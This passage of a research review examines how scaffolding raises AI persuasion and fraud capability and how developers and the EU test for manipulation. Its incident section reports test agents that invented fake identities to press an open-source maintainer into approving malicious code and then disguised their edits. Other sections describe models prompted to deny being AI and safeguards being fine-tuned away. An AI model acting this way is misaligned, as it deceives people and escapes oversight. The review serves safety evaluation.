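More planning didn't always get a better deal. In bargaining with ChatGPT, the one-level planner got the buyer 64% of the way from the seller's target price to the buyer's own, and the two-level planner got 52%. The two-level planner closed deals faster, which is consistent with a reward for finishing in fewer turns. With GPT-4o-mini, the two planners got almost the same price.

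Making simulated listeners harder to persuade is not simple. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) told simulated donors to resist, but dropped the instruction because the donors became biased and repetitive. *DiPS* (2026), which selects a strategy for persuading residents to evacuate, used simulated residents in its first experiment, and two people checked a language model's verdicts on whether the residents left.

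*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) tests scaffolded models in debates with people, but its scaffolds add cooperating agents and document retrieval instead of a tree search. Its 36 debates are split between GPT-4o and Grok-3, with three set-ups each. That leaves about six debates per combination, far too few to detect anything but a very large uplift. Of GDP-Zero and the newer rehearsal planner, only GDP-Zero has a reported live test with people, and that test used a model from 2023.

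### Better talk or better moves?

In Diplomacy, most of the measured benefit of planning came from better moves. Cicero won even though it persuaded human players half as often as other humans did, and Devstral-Small won more after a prompt changed how it moved its units. Among the general models, o3 kept unusually good relationships with other players, but its lead over Kimi-K2 was larger in games without messages (3.1 points) than in games with them (0.65). Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 may have been reluctant to attack its friends.

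Skill at choosing moves is hard to separate completely from skill at persuasion, because a good plan can also be a good offer to another player. In one test game, Cicero played France and tried to keep Tunis, which Turkey demanded. Cicero pointed out other territories Turkey could take and the moves that would win them, and Turkey agreed. The planner had found moves that would benefit Turkey, and the language model only had to describe them.

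Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in players' messages. Discussing specific moves correlated most strongly with gaining supply centres (r = 0.24), followed by building rapport (r = 0.20). Neither correlation shows that the tactic caused the gains, since players in strong positions may have more moves to discuss.

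The charity conversations test social skill better than Diplomacy does, because the persuader has nothing to trade and can only choose what to say. Planning did better with judge models and improved some ratings from a few dozen people, but no one has shown that it raises donations. A fraud or a sales call falls between Diplomacy and the charity conversations. The caller chooses the words, but also what to offer, how much to ask for and when to ask, and a planner could improve those decisions even if it didn't improve the wording.

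## Automated systems that research and contact real people

The trackers and planners tested so far worked inside a single conversation or game. A fraudster's scaffold also has to research the target, choose a pretext, make contact and continue the conversation if the target replies. Linking these steps could raise the share of targets who fall for a scam, or it could leave that share unchanged but let the fraudster reach many more people for the same money. Researchers can't ethically defraud anyone, so their experiments count harmless substitutes, such as clicks on a link.

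### Phishing emails in 2024

Phishing messages try to trick recipients into clicking a link or giving away information, and spear phishing messages are written for a particular person or group. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested a fully automated system. An agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for each target and wrote a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write an email.

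The 101 participants came from universities and the surrounding areas. They had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails in return for a $5 gift card or donation, and learned only afterwards that the researchers were counting clicks. Each person received one of four kinds of email, chosen at random.

| Email | Tailored to | Clicked the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic, adapted from ordinary spam | Hardly at all | 12% |
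| Written by human experts | The group | 54% |
| Fully automated | The individual | 54% |
| Automated, with a person checking and correcting | The individual | 56% |

The automated emails clearly beat the generic one, but it is much less certain that they matched the expert emails. Each group had about 25 people, so the difference between the automated and expert emails has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The rates were probably higher among people who read their email, since only 60 of the 101 people either clicked or claimed their reward within a week.

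The 42-point gap between the automated and generic emails combines the effects of the background research, the long prompt that Heiding and colleagues refined over many tests, and Claude's ability to write a more plausible email than a spammer. The study can't isolate the scaffold's uplift because nobody received an email that Claude had written without the background research. The experts got the same click rate as the automated emails by sending everyone in their group one email about research jobs. For this audience, a relevant offer may have mattered more than individual details.

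Participants gave the research more credit in their own explanations. About 40% of responses from the two automated groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. Personal data added less than half a point to opinion change in the political conversations. It could plausibly matter more in a first email, because the recipient hasn't yet said anything the sender could adapt to.

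The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of targets and described the wrong person for 4%. Participants had stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made profiling them easier. A fraudster who starts with only a name would probably make more mistakes.

These results are two years old, and stronger models have since replaced both models. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examines emails that language models write from people's public social media posts. In its user study, participants rated how suspicious the emails seemed, because the researchers considered it ethically problematic to send them to unsuspecting targets. One group rated three AI-written emails and another rated three real phishing emails, and both groups also saw two harmless ones. People asked to judge an email probably examine it more carefully than people clearing an inbox, so these ratings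 can't be converted into click rates. The study also compared the AI-written emails with existing phishing emails, not with emails from a model without scaffolding.

### What the same money buys

Heiding and colleagues researched four targets by hand and wrote to them, which took about 34 minutes each. The automated system spent about four cents per email on model fees. To estimate profits, the researchers assumed that a generic email takes 15 minutes of human time, an expert one 30 minutes and an automated one a single minute, with about four and a half minutes when a person checks it. Sending any email costs another cent. Using the average Russian wage, which was one of the two wages they tried, $100 would buy the following:

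| Email | Cost per target | Targets reached | Clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | $1.38 | 73 | 8 |
| Expert | $2.75 | 36 | 20 |
| Fully automated | $0.14 | 708 | 381 |
| Automated and checked | $0.45 | 222 | 124 |

On these figures, automation gets about 19 times as many clicks as the experts do for the same money. The click rates are equal, so all of that gain comes from reaching more people. Checking the emails makes them slightly more successful but costs more than it brings in.

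The calculation overstates the cost of the human-written emails, though, because it includes writing time for every copy, when everyone in the experiment's expert group got the same text. Half an hour of work spread over 24 recipients costs about 11 cents per email, which makes the expert email slightly cheaper per click than the automated one. A generic email costs little more than the one cent for sending it. If 12% of recipients still clicked, $100 would produce more than 1,000 clicks, the most of any method.

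Recipients of a mass email would probably click less often than people in the study who received the generic email. That email mentioned a research seminar and went to people at universities, so it was better targeted than most spam, and filters can more easily block a message sent to thousands of people. Automation therefore saves the most when each target needs a different message. Heiding and colleagues likewise expect that a single expert email would not work on a large and varied audience.

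Their profit estimates depend even more on what happens after someone clicks, which they didn't measure. They assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136, and they took the percentage of clicks that lead to a payment from legitimate online marketing. At a mid-range rate of 2.35%, an automated email earns about $1.72 on average. Building the system would cost an estimated $16,120, so the fraudster would break even after about 10,000 targets. The break-even point rises to 54,000 targets at the lowest rate they considered and falls to under 3,000 at the highest. The headline claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable relies on the same assumptions.

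### A week of friendly messages

Romance-baiting scams require longer deception than an email does. The fraudster poses as a friend or romantic partner for weeks before steering the victim towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of trafficking, and then tested whether an AI agent could build the trust these scams rely on.

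Twenty-two volunteers texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each, and thought both were people. One was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had an invented life story, an agenda for each day, summaries of earlier conversations, and software that made its texting look human. The other was a university employee with six hours of training and a similar agenda. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

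| | AI agent | Human partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installed the app | 46% | 18% |
| Share of the volunteers' messages received | about 70–80% | about 20–30% |

The volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the agent overall (p = 0.007), with the clearest difference in emotional trust. They rated it as more reliable too, but that difference could be due to chance.

The compliance result is less certain than the percentages make it look, because only about ten people installed the agent's app and four installed the human's. If all four also installed the agent's app, six people complied only with the agent and nobody complied only with the human. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both apps, the figure is 18%. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may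 have found the agent's app more useful.

The human partners weren't real scammers either. They did the job as part of their normal duties, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these partners lacked a professional's months of practice, so beating them doesn't show that the agent would outperform an experienced operator. The study also can't show how well the agent keeps a stranger's interest, because the volunteers had agreed to talk every day. Of the 32 people who started, ten dropped out, for reasons that Gressel and colleagues say were unrelated to the study.

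This experiment didn't test a bare model either. Gressel and colleagues argue that an ordinary chatbot would have given itself away, because it answers instantly and never writes first. That is likely, but it doesn't show how much each of the other additions helped. The memory, for instance, may have mattered less than one would expect. The agent sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, and volunteers accepted a brief apology for being forgetful.

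A prompt was enough to make models lie about being AI. Gressel and colleagues gave the agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each model five questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times apiece. The models did not admit to being AI in any of the 300 answers. In the main experiment, some volunteers had doubts about the agent, but nearly all ended up believing it was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained clues. People who already expect to meet AI online might notice those clues sooner.

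Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful content, flagged 98% of simulated tax scams but didn't correctly identify any of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. Tax scammers threaten people, whereas the early weeks of a romance scam consist of sympathy and small talk. A test that counts manipulative techniques such as false urgency could miss this kind of manipulation for the same reason.

### More victims per target or more targets per dollar

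The phishing system did no better per target than the experts, though the sample was too small to be sure. Its advantage was that it could write individual emails far more cheaply. The romance agent did better per target than the humans it was compared with, but Gressel and colleagues don't report what it cost to run. Their interviewees said cost was the main obstacle to using such agents, because forced labour was still cheaper than model access. A long relationship takes many more model calls than an email, and the agent's prompts also included a growing record of earlier days.

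The interviews took place between 2022 and 2025, so the comparison may have changed as prices fell. The potential saving is large, because in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust, mostly by sending scripted messages. Senior staff took over to get the money, a stage that insiders considered too important to automate.

Scammers already use AI without fully autonomous agents. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. A few operations were also testing ways for one worker to talk to several victims at once. AI help of this kind could increase both the number of targets and the success rate, especially when the worker doesn't speak the victim's language. An experiment that compares an autonomous agent with an unaided person measures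 neither effect, because the scammers that person is meant to represent already use AI.

### Social engineering that nobody asked for

Heiding's and Gressel's teams built their scaffolds to deceive people, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that deceived people in July 2026 during a test unrelated to persuasion. The institute was running a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent tries to find a protected piece of data. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and the institute had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

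AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, which anyone can use and propose changes to. It looked up the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to people to get them to run malicious code. The maintainer refused to approve the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

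No one had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of trying to complete the task. With only general tools and a difficult goal, the agent researched its targets, created false identities and kept pressuring them. The developers of the phishing and romance systems had to design these behaviours into their scaffolds. The news site The Record points out that earlier cases documented by the evaluation group METR targeted automated graders, not people.

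The incident isn't a measure of how good Mythos 5 is at social engineering. The attempt on the maintainer failed, but one attempt is too few to estimate a success rate, and almost all of the behaviour came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The figure of nine runs in 43 is also a poor guide to how often the model would try, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents acted the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

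Uplift also can't be calculated, because there was no comparison. A bare model without internet access could not have contacted anyone, so comparing it with the agent would show only that the agent had the opportunity to do so. A more useful comparison would keep the tools the same and vary the rest of the scaffold, such as the instructions about what the agent may do.

It is also unclear whether the agent understood that its targets were real, and AISI says the evidence so far is mixed. According to The Record, a smaller Anthropic model that summarises Mythos 5's private reasoning at one point refused to continue, on the grounds that it would not help with social engineering. AISI took this as a sign that the reasoning was deceptive. The refusal is reasonable evidence that the agent was planning to deceive someone, but the agent could still have been treating the maintainer as part of the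 exercise.

Gaps in the instructions may have contributed. OpenAI says in its account of the test that the agents weren't explicitly told how they could and couldn't use the open internet. Nobody had told them to avoid social engineering either. According to AISI, it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, behaved similarly in simulations, creating fake identities and attempting attacks on the maintainers of open-source projects. Such simulations can show that a model will attempt an attack, but not whether a real maintainer would have fallen for it.

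In its own simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings can be correct, since they come from different tests, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra to attempt fewer of these attacks than Sol.

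## What developers and regulators require of manipulation tests

A developer's own safety policy and the EU's AI Act mainly determine how it tests a model for manipulation before release, and with what scaffold. The Act places its heaviest duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Most of these companies have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply.

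The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on large-scale harm, requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the deliberate use of persuasion, deception or personalised messages to distort what people believe or do, when the targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It particularly emphasises multi-turn conversations and people who are unaware of the influence.

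This definition covers a chatbot that a political party secretly runs across a whole country before an election, but not one that sways a single resident over a congestion charge. Romance-baiting scams are harder to classify, because each conversation has one victim but the operators contact many people.

For each of the four risks, a signatory must write scenarios of how harm could occur, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It must also define measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too.

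A company can skip the independent tests if it shows that a new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, partly by comparing their scores on short benchmarks. This method is poorly suited to manipulation. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, changing the prompt moved GPT-5 from first to last of four models, so a benchmark with only one scaffold could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

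### Matching what misusers could build

The Code requires evaluators to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing time, or by fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the scenario they are testing. They must also match the model's expected use, including scaffolds planned for it and any the company knows are already used with similar models.

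Developers supply some of these scaffolds themselves. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which assesses harmful manipulation, describes a model that customers can run as a single agent or as several agents working together. Testing only the single agent would not meet the Code's standard for a model sold in both forms.

How demanding the duty to match misusers is depends on the scenario, which the company writes. If the misuser is an amateur with a chatbot account, the test would need only a system prompt and a few drafts per reply. A fraud ring could add the automated research and week-long memory used in the phishing and romance experiments. A well-funded campaign could collect tens of thousands of conversations with measured outcomes and train a scoring model to select replies. A company that considered only the amateur could therefore run a much weaker test and still claim to have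 matched its misuser. The Code asks for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, which gives regulators grounds to object but no clear standard.

Evaluators should also get, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This matters for a model like GPT-5.2, whose ability to promote conspiracy theories is unknown because it mostly declined to try. Under the Code, 20 business days or more is long enough for most tests. A team could run a survey experiment in that time, but not find out whether a change in opinion lasts for months.

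The rules leave a larger gap for small models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, because the Code addresses risks specific to the most capable models. Reply selection made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, but training the Llama model took less than a tenth of the computation at which the Act presumes a systemic risk. A weak model with a strong scaffold can therefore fall outside the rules even if it is as persuasive as a model they cover.

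### Improvements that come after the test

Evaluators can only match scaffolds they know about or can invent. The elicitation gap is the difference between what they get out of a model and what someone with more time or better techniques could.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that this gap can be large. They reviewed published results on five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating data for further training. Some of these involve fine-tuning, which typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and the others don't change the model's weights.

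The results came from different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. For example, if a search tool raises a model's test score from 60 to 70, and training the model with ten times the compute would also raise it to 70, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 10. Most of the improvements they reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. The benchmarks behind these figures tested skills such as mathematics and coding, not persuasion.

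The political experiments with 19 models allow the same calculation for persuasion. In them, a tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points of opinion change, so an addition that raises opinion change by *g* points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(*g* ÷ 1.59).

| Addition | Gain in points | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information prompt | 2.29 | 28 |
| Reply selection, open models | 2.32 | 29 |
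| Reply selection, frontier models | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| Personal data | 0.43 | 1.9 |

The unit works badly for persuasion, though, because it depends heavily on the estimate that ten times more compute adds 1.59 points. If it had added only half as much, the information prompt's gain would be about 760 instead of 28, even though the prompt would be no more persuasive. The trend also didn't hold among commercial models, so a gain expressed in this unit has no clear meaning for most of the models the Code covers. Points of opinion change are easier to interpret.

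Current rules allow for the elicitation gap without putting a number on it. The European Commission's Code requires signatories, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to include an "appropriate" safety margin for improvements after the test, weak elicitation during it, and safeguards that people get around. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds keep improving. In 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead called for a new assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. None of these documents explains how to estimate how much a new scaffold might add to a manipulation score.

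The Code's suggestions for monitoring a model after release include checking software repositories and public forums to see how people use it. This could reveal a persuasion scaffold that someone publishes, but not one that a fraud ring keeps private.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) calls for action when a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could contribute to severe harm if it had no safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in extra harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The level therefore concerns the total effect of the model and its scaffold, and the scaffold's uplift matters only if it raises the system to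 that level.

Google DeepMind tries to test each model with scaffolds and computing time like those of the systems people will probably build with it. The company already promised "appropriate scaffolding" in the February 2025 version of its safety framework. The current version adds computing time and ties the choice of both to specific threats. Neither version commits the company to matching a particular kind of misuser, as the EU Code does.

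The framework acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than Google's evaluators do, which is a reason for cautious tests. It makes an exception for AI research because Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder at that than it does. The same exception would be hard to defend for manipulation, because a political campaign or scam operation has good reason to spend more on a persuasion scaffold than a safety team would.

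Google assesses a model before its first external release, and again if a later version is substantially more capable. A new scaffold built by someone else doesn't change the model, so it wouldn't clearly trigger another assessment. But Google says it uses information from monitoring and may test more often if progress outpaces its safety buffer.

Google calls the manipulation level exploratory and expects it may change substantially. For biological and similar weapons and for some risks of misalignment, Google's framework also has a lower "tracked" level with lighter precautions. Manipulation has no such level, so a model just below the critical level counts as an acceptable risk.

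Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among the company's four risk domains, and Google concluded that the model had not reached a critical level in any of them. Akbulut and colleagues tested the same model on people in their nine studies, which Google DeepMind (2026) presents alongside the new level as part of its work on misuse. Because those studies varied only the system prompt, they are good evidence of what an operator could do with a paragraph of instructions, but they can't show how close Gemini would come to the level with reply selection or several weeks of memory. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on elicitation.

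### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat persuasion

OpenAI once tracked persuasion more formally than Google now tracks manipulation. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated models from low to critical on persuasion, cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The revision announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion.

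OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems persuasion raises needed society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for labelling where content comes from. It planned to deal with the rest through its usage rules and by investigating misuse of its products, including influence operations. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and disputes these reasons in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

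Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI was considering only mundane and reversible kinds of persuasion, and that the threat would not stay limited to those. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion from its core risks to broader social and regulatory questions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. That change also affects elicitation, since misusers can fine-tune a model as well as build a scaffold for it.

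OpenAI has since returned manipulation to its policies in a weaker form. The Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet the EU Code and a California law, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out capability tiers for the other three and says that OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe their harms would be, but it does neither for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release.

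That position is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires tests, estimates and measurable levels for each of the four named risks. The Code lets companies use other criteria only for risks not on that list. OpenAI could point out that the published document is a summary, so the version regulators receive may contain more. It could also argue that monitoring is an alternative method, which the Code recognises if a company can demonstrate that the method is at least as safe. OpenAI would need evidence for that, and its policy of treating test results as a lower bound doesn't help if there is no test.

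Part of the difficulty is OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which gives the example of a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A slow change in public opinion or thousands of small frauds would not fit this example, because neither is a single incident.

Anthropic also left persuasion out of the commitments in its 2024 policy, saying that researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough. But Anthropic has signed the Code, which requires it to assess manipulation whether or not its own policy does.

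### Testing whether a model will try

Experiments with people are slow, and nobody can ethically test whether a model could talk volunteers into terrorism. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, from the research organisation FAR.AI. The tested model is told to persuade a simulated user, who starts with a belief and replies to the model. A separate model then judges whether each message contains an attempt to persuade. The 600 topics range from "cake is better than pie" to kidnapping people for ransom.

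The judge counts attempts whether or not the simulated user is persuaded. Kowal and colleagues reasonably justify this by noting that simulated users are a poor guide to how real people would respond, and that even a very low success rate would be serious for something like terrorist recruitment.

In the 2025 tests, every model argued for harmless claims when asked, and many also argued for dangerous ones. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most harmful topics. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the time on such topics, depending on the kind of harm. After the researchers fine-tuned it to ignore its safeguards, it almost never refused.

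A model's willingness to persuade can also change quickly from one version to the next. Kowal and colleagues told Google about their most extreme results, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics. FAR.AI then tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics, but Gemini became worse again with Gemini 3 Pro.

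Gausen lists five ways to test influence and says the most common are the two that need the fewest resources, checking for refusals and running conversations with simulated users. The FAR.AI test combines these two, so it is easy to run on every new version of a model. But it can't detect most of what a scaffold adds, because it measures attempts rather than success. A belief tracker that doubled a model's success rate would not change the score if the model made the same number of attempts. The test suits the part of the EU Code on model propensities, but a company would need another test for capabilities. A low score also doesn't protect against someone who can fine-tune away the model's refusals.

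### Monitoring instead of testing

Critics sometimes underrate the case for relying on usage policies and monitoring. A company that hosts a model can see every call a scaffold makes to it, including private notes about the target and unsent drafts. An elaborate scaffold might therefore be easier to spot than an ordinary chat. Monitoring can also catch a campaign spread over thousands of conversations, which no test with volunteers reproduces. Tests may also exaggerate the danger, since covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use has moved opinions far less than open persuasion in survey conversations.

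For a related reason, Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for models that reach its manipulation level. It expects harm from manipulation to build up more slowly than some other harms, which would give society time to defend itself.

All of this depends on the company running the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't see the conversations or close accounts. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing the weights may let people remove the model's safeguards. A usage policy still formally applies, but a fraudster can ignore it.

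Scaffolds around a hosted model are harder to hide completely from the company that runs it, because their calls pass through its servers. But an operator can split the calls between accounts and providers so that no company sees the whole operation. The operator could also draft replies with a hosted model and choose among them with a scoring model on its own computer. Even the calls a company sees may look harmless, as did the simulated romance-baiting conversations that Llama Guard 3 missed.

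Monitoring is therefore a reasonable second defence for hosted models but doesn't work for models with open weights. For an open model, the pre-release test is the developer's last chance to act on the results, so weak elicitation does more harm. The EU Code requires both testing and monitoring. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office and signatories discussed in July how information about real-world use could complement pre-release tests.

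When Google decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. If a downloadable model with a good scaffold is already as manipulative as a new hosted model, Google could conclude that releasing the new one adds little risk. That may be true of each release, but if one company after another reasons this way, the overall risk could rise to a level that none of them has judged acceptable.

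### What the Commission can enforce

The European Commission could not penalise a company that neglected these duties until August 2026. Since 2 August, it can demand information, get access to a model for its own evaluations, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The risks that providers must address include harmful manipulation (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

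The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its powers if those fail. For manipulation, its most useful power may be access to the model. The Office could test the model with a stronger scaffold than the company used, and would not have to accept the company's assumption about who would misuse it.

Developers who build scaffolds around someone else's model have separate obligations. The Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and since August it has also required chatbots to tell users they are not human. The AI Office enforces these rules when one company provides both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other cases, including most third-party scaffolds. Gressel and colleagues' romance agent, which denied being an AI, would break the disclosure rule if someone used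 it on the public, but a scammer already committing fraud has little reason to obey the rule.

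## Designing a manipulation test that allows for added scaffolds

The EU Code requires companies to match what likely misusers could build, but it leaves the method to them. A workable test has five steps:

1. Name the harmful outcome and the people most likely to want it.
2. List the scaffolds those people could afford.
3. Screen the list cheaply with simulated targets and judge models.
4. Test the strongest scaffolds on people, alongside the bare model and a control group.
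5. Report the bare score, the best scaffolded score, the cost of the scaffold and the uncertainty.

### The outcome, the actor and the budget

Choosing the outcome to measure comes first because different scaffolds suit different outcomes. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions, the information prompt, which had worked best at changing opinions, was the weakest of eight strategies. An evaluator who is concerned about behavior but measures opinions could therefore discard the most dangerous scaffold.

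Asking people what they thought of the chatbot is an even poorer substitute. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, another person or nobody. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it gave them more facts, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People can therefore find a chatbot convincing without acting differently. The study leaves open whether AI can raise giving, because the chatbots were there to advise, and recommendations that pointed in different directions could have cancelled out. Ratings can't identify harm either. Costello and colleagues report that models promoting a conspiracy theory were rated as more informative and collaborative by the people who talked to them than models arguing against one.

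A manipulation test also needs an outcome that is bad for the target. A resident who comes to support the congestion charge may have good reasons, so their support alone doesn't show that they were manipulated. The advice experiment with GPT-4o gave every request one good option and three harmful ones. A fraud test can use a harmless substitute for the real loss, such as the app that volunteers installed in the romance-baiting experiment.

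The budget for scaffolds depends on which actor the test is meant to represent. Suppose a lobby group wants to sway a city's residents on the charge, using a chatbot that hides its aim. The group can write a long prompt, buy personal data and pay for a dozen drafts of every reply. The scoring model for choosing among the drafts is much harder to build, but it is safer to assume that the group could get one, because a single leaked copy would let anyone select replies cheaply.

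### Screening with simulated targets

Ten scaffold additions that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations, far too many to test on people. Testing on simulated targets can narrow the combinations, but the choice of simulated target can change which persuader looks best.

The repetition program that Moore and colleagues tested did well with two listeners played by ordinary language models but came last with a third listener, which updated a network of beliefs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive with the third listener than with the other two. An evaluator using one of the ordinary listeners would have sent the repetition program to the final round ahead of most of the five leading models.

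Simulated listeners can also be easy to persuade in one direction and impossible to persuade in the other. In one case, a listener that strongly opposed letting felons vote moved almost completely in favour after four turns with GPT-5. When the same kind of listener started out strongly in favour, GPT-5's arguments against had no effect. A scaffold tested only on arguments in favour would have looked extremely persuasive.

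The belief network is probably the better simulated listener, but the evidence is limited. A judge model rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for how humanlike they were, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for those with an ordinary simulated listener. But when Moore and colleagues compared each listener's belief changes with those of actual people, the average error was almost the same for the network (0.143) as for the others (0.145). They describe this comparison, which used 76 people and one topic, as a pilot.

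Targets differ as much when the persuader tries to influence another working agent. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one agent negotiate a meeting time with another. Telling the first agent to use persuasion raised the share of negotiations in which it got its preferred slot from 2.7% to 36.3%, but a similar share ended with no meeting, so its average result barely changed. The instruction made results worse in five of six pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, mostly because Claude offered a compromise and the persuader held out for more. With the other two targets, it improved results in seven of twelve pairings. The researchers could reliably detect only large effects in individual pairings, but a screen that used Claude alone would probably have rejected an instruction that worked on other models.

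A weak screen loses most of the benefit of having many candidate scaffolds. Suppose the true effects of ten scaffolds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. With a perfect screen, the top-ranked scaffold would be about 1.5 points better than average. If screening scores correlate at only 0.3 with results on people, it would be about half a point better.

An evaluator can check the screen before relying on it. In political conversations, the information prompt should persuade a simulated listener more than the basic prompt does, and deep canvassing and moral reframing should persuade it less, as happened with people. It also helps to use several dissimilar targets and keep any scaffold that does well with at least one. The evaluator should also include a few randomly chosen low-ranked scaffolds in the test with people. If one of them does well there, the screen has probably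 missed others.

### Adding up the gains

If the information prompt, personal data and reply selection all pass the screen, adding their average gains from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives a rough forecast of their combined effect.

| Component | Points of opinion change |
| --- | --- |
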